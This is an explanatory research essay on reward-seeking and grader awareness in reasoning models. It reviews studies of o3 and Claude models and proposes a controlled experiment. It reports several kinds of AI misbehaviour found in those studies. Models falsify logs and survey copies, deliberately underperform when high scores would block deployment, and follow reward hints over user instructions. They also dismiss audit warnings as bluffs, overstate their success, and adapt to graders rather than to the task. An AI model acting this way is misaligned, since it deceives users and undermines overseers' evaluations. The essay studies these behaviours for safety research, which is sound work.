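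Longer reasoning does not explain the rise in metagaming. In one task, the model records readings above a permitted limit and can falsify the log. Metagaming on this task increased steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

Better detection of tests doesn't seem to explain it either. When researchers asked o3 afterwards whether a transcript came from a test or from real use, its answers did not improve significantly over the same period. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that training may have changed the model's propensity rather than its capability. In terms of the toy equations, the chance of thinking about the evaluator rose while at least one relevant skill did not improve. But spotting a test is only a small part of predicting a grader, and the study did not measure how well o3 could predict its graders' scores.

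The habit also depended on the situation. In one version of an evaluation, the researchers told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and in another that scoring below it would. Reasoning about the evaluation rose significantly only in the first version, where a model might have a reason to fail on purpose, whereas a verbal tic should have increased in both.

One of the researchers later reported that such reasoning hardly appeared in very simple Python exercises, open-ended chat questions, or tasks where a user explicitly permitted something that would otherwise look risky. Among about 100 variants of the permission tasks, one led to long reasoning about grading, a request for a convincing phishing email to use in a training course. The researcher's informal rule was to imagine a model that has seen only tasks with checked outcomes, and to ask when thinking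 about the check would have helped it.

o3 rarely wrote about a grader on simple Python exercises, which is odd because short Python tasks gave the contrastive test some of its clearest results. If the two sets of exercises are alike, o3's code followed the grader's supposed preferences even where its reasoning rarely mentioned a grader. Counting such mentions would then understate how much the grader mattered.

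Word searches would also understate how often o3 referred to whoever was judging it. Late in training, it increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for this, and the researchers had to read many transcripts by hand to notice.

### What the reward could have strengthened

o3 thought about graders more as training went on. Reward for exploiting loopholes explains this poorly, because the rate of successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very low throughout. Something else must have kept the habit growing.

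Thinking about a grader can also help with honest work. In the working-days example, a model that considers whether hidden tests cover Christmas week will add the holiday check, which the user also wanted. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming "convergently useful", meaning that many kinds of training could favor it. On this reading, tasks that leave some requirements unstated would be enough for outcome-based reinforcement learning to strengthen reasoning about graders, even without a badly flawed grader.

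The habit may also have grown as a by-product of reading tasks more carefully, without earning extra reward. The study does not report the skill gap, meaning the extra reward that such reasoning earned, which would show whether this happened.

Over training, o3's behavior changed less than its writing. In one evaluation, the model fills in a private survey about possible upgrades, then must give a copy to a safety board that will deny upgrades to a power-seeking model. o3 came to consider a wider range of ideas about what the environment rewarded, but it falsified the copy about as often at the end of training as at the start. The researchers also looked for the general bad character that other models have developed after learning to cheat, and found no case of it.

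The 2% at the start is the only visible precursor. It could have come from text about AI testing or from earlier training stages. Schoen and Nitishinskaya do not report whether o3 had gone through preference training before this stretch.

### A reward hint against an instruction

The evaluations were complicated enough that many motives could explain any one answer, so the researchers built the much simpler setting described in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*. The user's instruction conflicts with a hint that looks like stray metadata and offers a reward for giving an odd number. The example quoted earlier from Højmark and colleagues, which requests an odd number but rewards even outputs, has the same form. The setting has no scenario that could be real or fake, so a model gains little by considering whether it is being tested.

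The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than both the early checkpoint and the released o3, under every wording of the instruction. Over training, o3 increasingly followed hints labeled "score" or "grade", but it did not follow them when the label was "cost" or "loss". A model that obeyed any odd-looking tag in its prompt would have followed all four. However, the model also ignored the label "evaluation", which, unlike a cost or loss, is not something to minimize, so it may have been reacting to particular words more than to the idea of reward.

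When the researchers rewrote one of these hints in Brainfuck, a programming language notorious for being almost impossible to reason in, the late checkpoint decoded it without tools and followed it. The model still followed hints some of the time after being told that doing so would be misaligned and that the researchers did not want it. Warnings about audits reduced the behavior only partly. When the prompt said that a person would review every violation, the model sometimes rationalized that the warning was a bluff.

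The warnings weaken but do not rule out the most innocent explanation, that the model believed the tag expressed what the developer really wanted. The researchers caution that the model repeatedly considers nearly every reading of the prompt, so the results show which reading each checkpoint leans toward, but not what it would do if it firmly believed one of them.

### Whether anything lies outside the task

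A published critique disputes the metagaming study's definition of metagaming. It argues that a language model receives only text, and that any capable model will consider where the text came from. According to the critique, the boundary between the scenario and what lies outside it exists in the researcher's mind, so a researcher who expects a model to overlook obvious signs of a test is asking it to guess where that boundary lies. The critique also argues that a model that reasoned about how to avoid metagaming would be metagaming.

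One of the study's authors conceded that the concept of metagaming is loose and needs a better definition, but said that many cases are clear. For example, a model may decide not to cheat on an engineering task because a monitor might notice, even though the task never mentioned one. The author also pointed out that the study had called metagaming harmless in itself.

The objection most weakens the claim that each flagged transcript shows something wrong, since a model that suspects a contrived test is often correct. It weakens the evidence for the trend less, because every checkpoint faced the same evaluations and the late ones produced much more of whatever the definition covers.

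The critic also distinguished habits instilled by reward from the flexible pursuit of reward, a point that bears more directly on reward-seeking. In ordinary use, models keep overstating their success even after a user makes clear that this is unwelcome. A model that wanted to satisfy the user, or even a gullible judge, should adapt, whereas a habit would persist. The study's author replied by citing the contrastive results, in which models wrote different code depending on the grader's supposed taste. The critic already accepted that models adapt to what they think a grader wants, and doubted only that this explains most everyday behavior.

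Another participant proposed a middle position. If a model can easily guess what its grader checks, it will pursue exactly that. If the grader scores many qualities on realistic requests, the easiest way to score well may be to do what the user wants. The same model could then look like a determined reward-seeker on one kind of task and an ordinary assistant on another, without any change in its motives.

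### After alignment training

OpenAI then gave o3 alignment training before release, with uneven effects. On an impossible coding task that tests whether the model falsely claims to have finished, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found metagaming in 62.1% of samples before the training and 58.3% after. In the log task, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and falsification from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the evaluation where high scores block deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and deliberate underperformance from 1.7% to 10.8%.

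The researchers think a model can get through alignment training by revising its guess about what an environment rewards. Such a model would give the answer its developers wanted but keep the reasoning they were trying to replace. The researchers could not yet tell whether the drop in the log task meant that o3 had learned to be honest for good reasons or had stopped writing its reasoning down.

The researchers also mention, without having studied it closely, that reasoning about the reward process increased when they gave safety-trained models further capabilities training. So the growth does not depend on starting from a model with no alignment training. Safety training usually includes human or model judgments of answers, so this is the closest thing to evidence about what happens when preference training comes first. But the researchers had no comparison model that skipped the safety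 training, so we cannot tell from this observation whether the earlier stage sped up the growth, slowed it or had no effect.

Released models rarely show the behavior in ordinary use. Human reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These rates are not comparable because they come from different models, and one counts conversations while the other counts replies.

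### Grader awareness in Claude's activations

If a model can think about its grader without writing it down, researchers can't rely on its written reasoning alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 examines written reasoning first. An automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts found that in roughly 0.1% of episodes, the model speculated about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the intent of the task. In one case from early in training, the model was adding a post to a business's scheduling tool, and nothing in the task indicated that anyone would grade it. The model asked itself what a grader would check and went through the likely items.

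The card also reports an analysis of the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder to translate activations into short descriptions in words. Researchers decoded 50 random points in each of tens of thousands of training episodes, and another model judged whether each description concerned a grader. In about 5% of episodes, the activations showed grader awareness that neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned. In 0.5% of all sampled episodes, the awareness looked exploitative, meaning the model seemed to be adapting its behavior to the grader at the expense of the task's aim.

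These figures are rough because the tool sometimes invents content, and Anthropic does not trust the method to give precise rates. The 0.5% also includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading. The gap between 0.1% and 5% still suggests that most thoughts about graders are never written out. However, the two figures measure different things, since the 0.1% counts only speculation that went against the task.

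Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one later model, extends the analysis. Anthropic studied another version of the model, which may differ from the released one in important ways. It divided coding environments by how easily a model could exploit their graders. In the high-risk environments, mainly those where another model judged how the work was done, grader awareness appeared in about 24% of episodes and exploitative awareness in about 6%. In the other environments, the rates were about 3% and 0.5%. Grader awareness increased during training in the high-risk environments, mostly in its passive form, where the model seems merely to register that a grader exists.

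Anthropic also tested whether this awareness affects behavior. The researchers compared the model's activations on a plain statement that it was writing code with its activations on a statement that a judge would grade the code. The difference gave them a direction that represents being graded, and they shifted the activations away from that direction while the model worked.

The model then less often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, or announced that it was following instructions. It also earned less of the reward these environments give for behavior. The content of its solutions changed little, and no severe misbehavior appeared. The researchers did not run the reverse test of pushing the model toward grader awareness to see whether it cheated more.

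The three habits can impress someone reading a report of the work, but a model needs none of them to pass a unit test. Since the judge both forms an opinion and sets the reward, approval-seeking and reward-seeking coincide here, and the experiment cannot separate them. It does suggest that awareness grows most where a judge has tastes the model can cater to. Two views predict this for different reasons. On the view that pleasing widens into reward-seeking, it happens because a judge that reads and evaluates resembles the raters the model already learned to please. On the selection view, it happens because guessing the judge's taste earns more reward than guessing what a good test suite contains.

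Deployment transcripts from inside Anthropic showed little grader awareness. To find out why, the researchers rewrote some training prompts to look like real use. The three habits and the reward declined, but awareness declined only modestly. Other features of the training prompts must therefore also produce the habits, perhaps through learned associations that involve no thought of a grader.

Neither card identifies the precursor. Anthropic trains its models on web text, text written by other models, and hired workers' choices between answers. Any of these could have taught the model to think about a judge before these measurements.

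### Dispositions that stay where they were learned

One experiment did control the precursor, which here was the model's prior knowledge. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic first taught models about particular reward hacks through documents or prompts. They then ran reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's real training that were vulnerable to those hacks. The models learned to hack, and they also became misaligned in ways unrelated to coding tests.

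They then applied preference training with chat-style prompts. Afterwards, the models behaved well in chats but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools over many steps. The training had mostly changed their behavior in situations similar to its prompts.

This casts some doubt on the idea that preference training installs a general disposition. If its effects stay close to the kinds of conversations that raters judged, a model might be eager to please in chat but begin outcome-based training on code with no special habit of thinking about evaluators. Similarly, a model that learned to chase test results might not do so in conversation, which would limit the harm. But MacDiarmid and colleagues applied preference training last, after the model had learned to hack. A disposition learned first, before any competing habit exists, could spread more widely.

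The o3 results differ from theirs. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the same misalignment tests on a model that reasoned about graders a great deal but rarely hacked successfully, and they found no misalignment. General misalignment may therefore come from being rewarded for cheating, while reasoning about graders can increase without misalignment. The comparison is only suggestive because the models, training data and graders all differed.

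### Reward as an end or as a means

Some of o3's reasoning reads like that of a terminal reward-seeker. In the survey task, it wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation". But a model can talk about reward without wanting it, as Turner warned, and o3's reasoning often contains several incompatible explanations of the same choice.

Deliberate underperformance alone reveals little about a model's aim, because models can do it for different reasons. The released o3 sometimes scored low on purpose when high scores would block its deployment, and the researchers think it did so at least partly because of that consequence. If so, it had an aim beyond the score. The late checkpoint from before alignment training sometimes did this too, but in at least some transcripts it had concluded that it was being tested for cunning, and it underperformed in order to pass.

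Researchers would normally try to settle the matter with an honest test of the kind Mallen describes. This is difficult with o3 because almost any mention of reward makes the model reason at length about what the testers want it to think they want. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had worked on it recalled that colleagues tended to dismiss o3 as a model that merely wanted reward on the current episode, which would make the results less worrying. The researcher concluded that "we can't tell what it is".

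A reader disagreed, arguing that the toy environment already works as an honest test because a schemer, or a model that wants influence in deployment, would not take such obvious bait and reveal a flaw that developers can easily train away. On this view, taking the bait points to a model that seeks reward on the episode.

The researcher gave several replies. In its reasoning, o3 does not treat the choice as a confession, and usually convinces itself that nobody will notice or that the developers intended it. Capabilities training had also never penalized o3 for looking misaligned, so it had no reason to avoid exposure. A schemer's reward-seeking might also have become a habit by then, much as Mallen and Shlegeris suggest. Finally, a model might judge, perhaps correctly, that developers would not undertake expensive retraining over a trick in a toy problem.

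The reader maintained that a coherent schemer would still be unwise to do this. That seems right, but it applies only to schemers that reason consistently, and o3's transcripts show very little consistency. The model's openness is some evidence against a careful, long-term plan. The researcher also doubts that o3 is pursuing one, mainly because models of its generation could not manage long tasks, but this argument will weaken as models improve.

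### The missing comparison

None of these studies varied preference training while keeping outcome-based training the same. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured one model through one sequence of training stages. Hu and colleagues came closest in design because they gave all their models the same grader, but they varied the text the models were trained on beforehand rather than the preference training.

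A suitable experiment would start with one base model that has had one round of supervised training on example conversations. People or the base model itself should write those conversations, so that the model doesn't pick up preferences that other models learned. Researchers would then make four copies of the trained model and give them identical outcome-based training.

| Copy | Preference training | What the copy isolates |
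|---|---|---|
| A | None | Growth from text prediction and supervised training alone |
| B | Ordinary comparisons, judged on the user's behalf | The effect of preference training as developers practice it |
| C | The same comparisons with winners chosen at random | The effect of extra training that carries no information about raters |
| D | Comparisons judged by named scorers whose tastes differ from the user's | The effect of learning to please whoever does the scoring |

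Before outcome-based training starts, the researchers would measure how often each copy reasons about its grader (the disposition), how much this reasoning improves its score on matched tasks (the benefit), and how well it forecasts the scores of an unfamiliar grader (the capability). They would repeat the measurements during training and finish with the contrastive test, which does not rely on what the model writes.

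If text prediction supplies everything needed, all four copies should become reward-seeking at about the same pace. If learning to please generalizes to seeking reward, B should do so faster than A and C, and D should be fastest. B could instead be slower than A if approval-seeking crowds out reward-seeking. Differences in initial success at the tasks would confound the comparison, so the researchers would need to match the copies on it.

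Measuring the starting rate takes many attempts when the behavior is rare. Suppose preference training doubled the rate of reasoning about the grader from 0.1% of attempts, the figure for off-task speculation in Opus 4.8's training, to 0.2%. By the toy equation, this would roughly halve the time until half of all attempts included such reasoning. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the start, at the 5% significance level, would require about 23,500 attempts from each copy. If the rates were 1% and 2%, about 2,300 would be enough.

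The researchers would also need several runs of each copy, because Geodesic's simulations show that chance differences in the first few steps can lead identical models to develop differently. Repeating the whole design on a base model trained without text about AI would show how much the effect of preference training depends on the model already knowing what a grader is. A model small enough to train this many times may almost never think about graders on its own. The researchers could first finetune it to do so, as *Physics of RL* proposes, but they would then be creating the disposition whose origin they wanted to trace.
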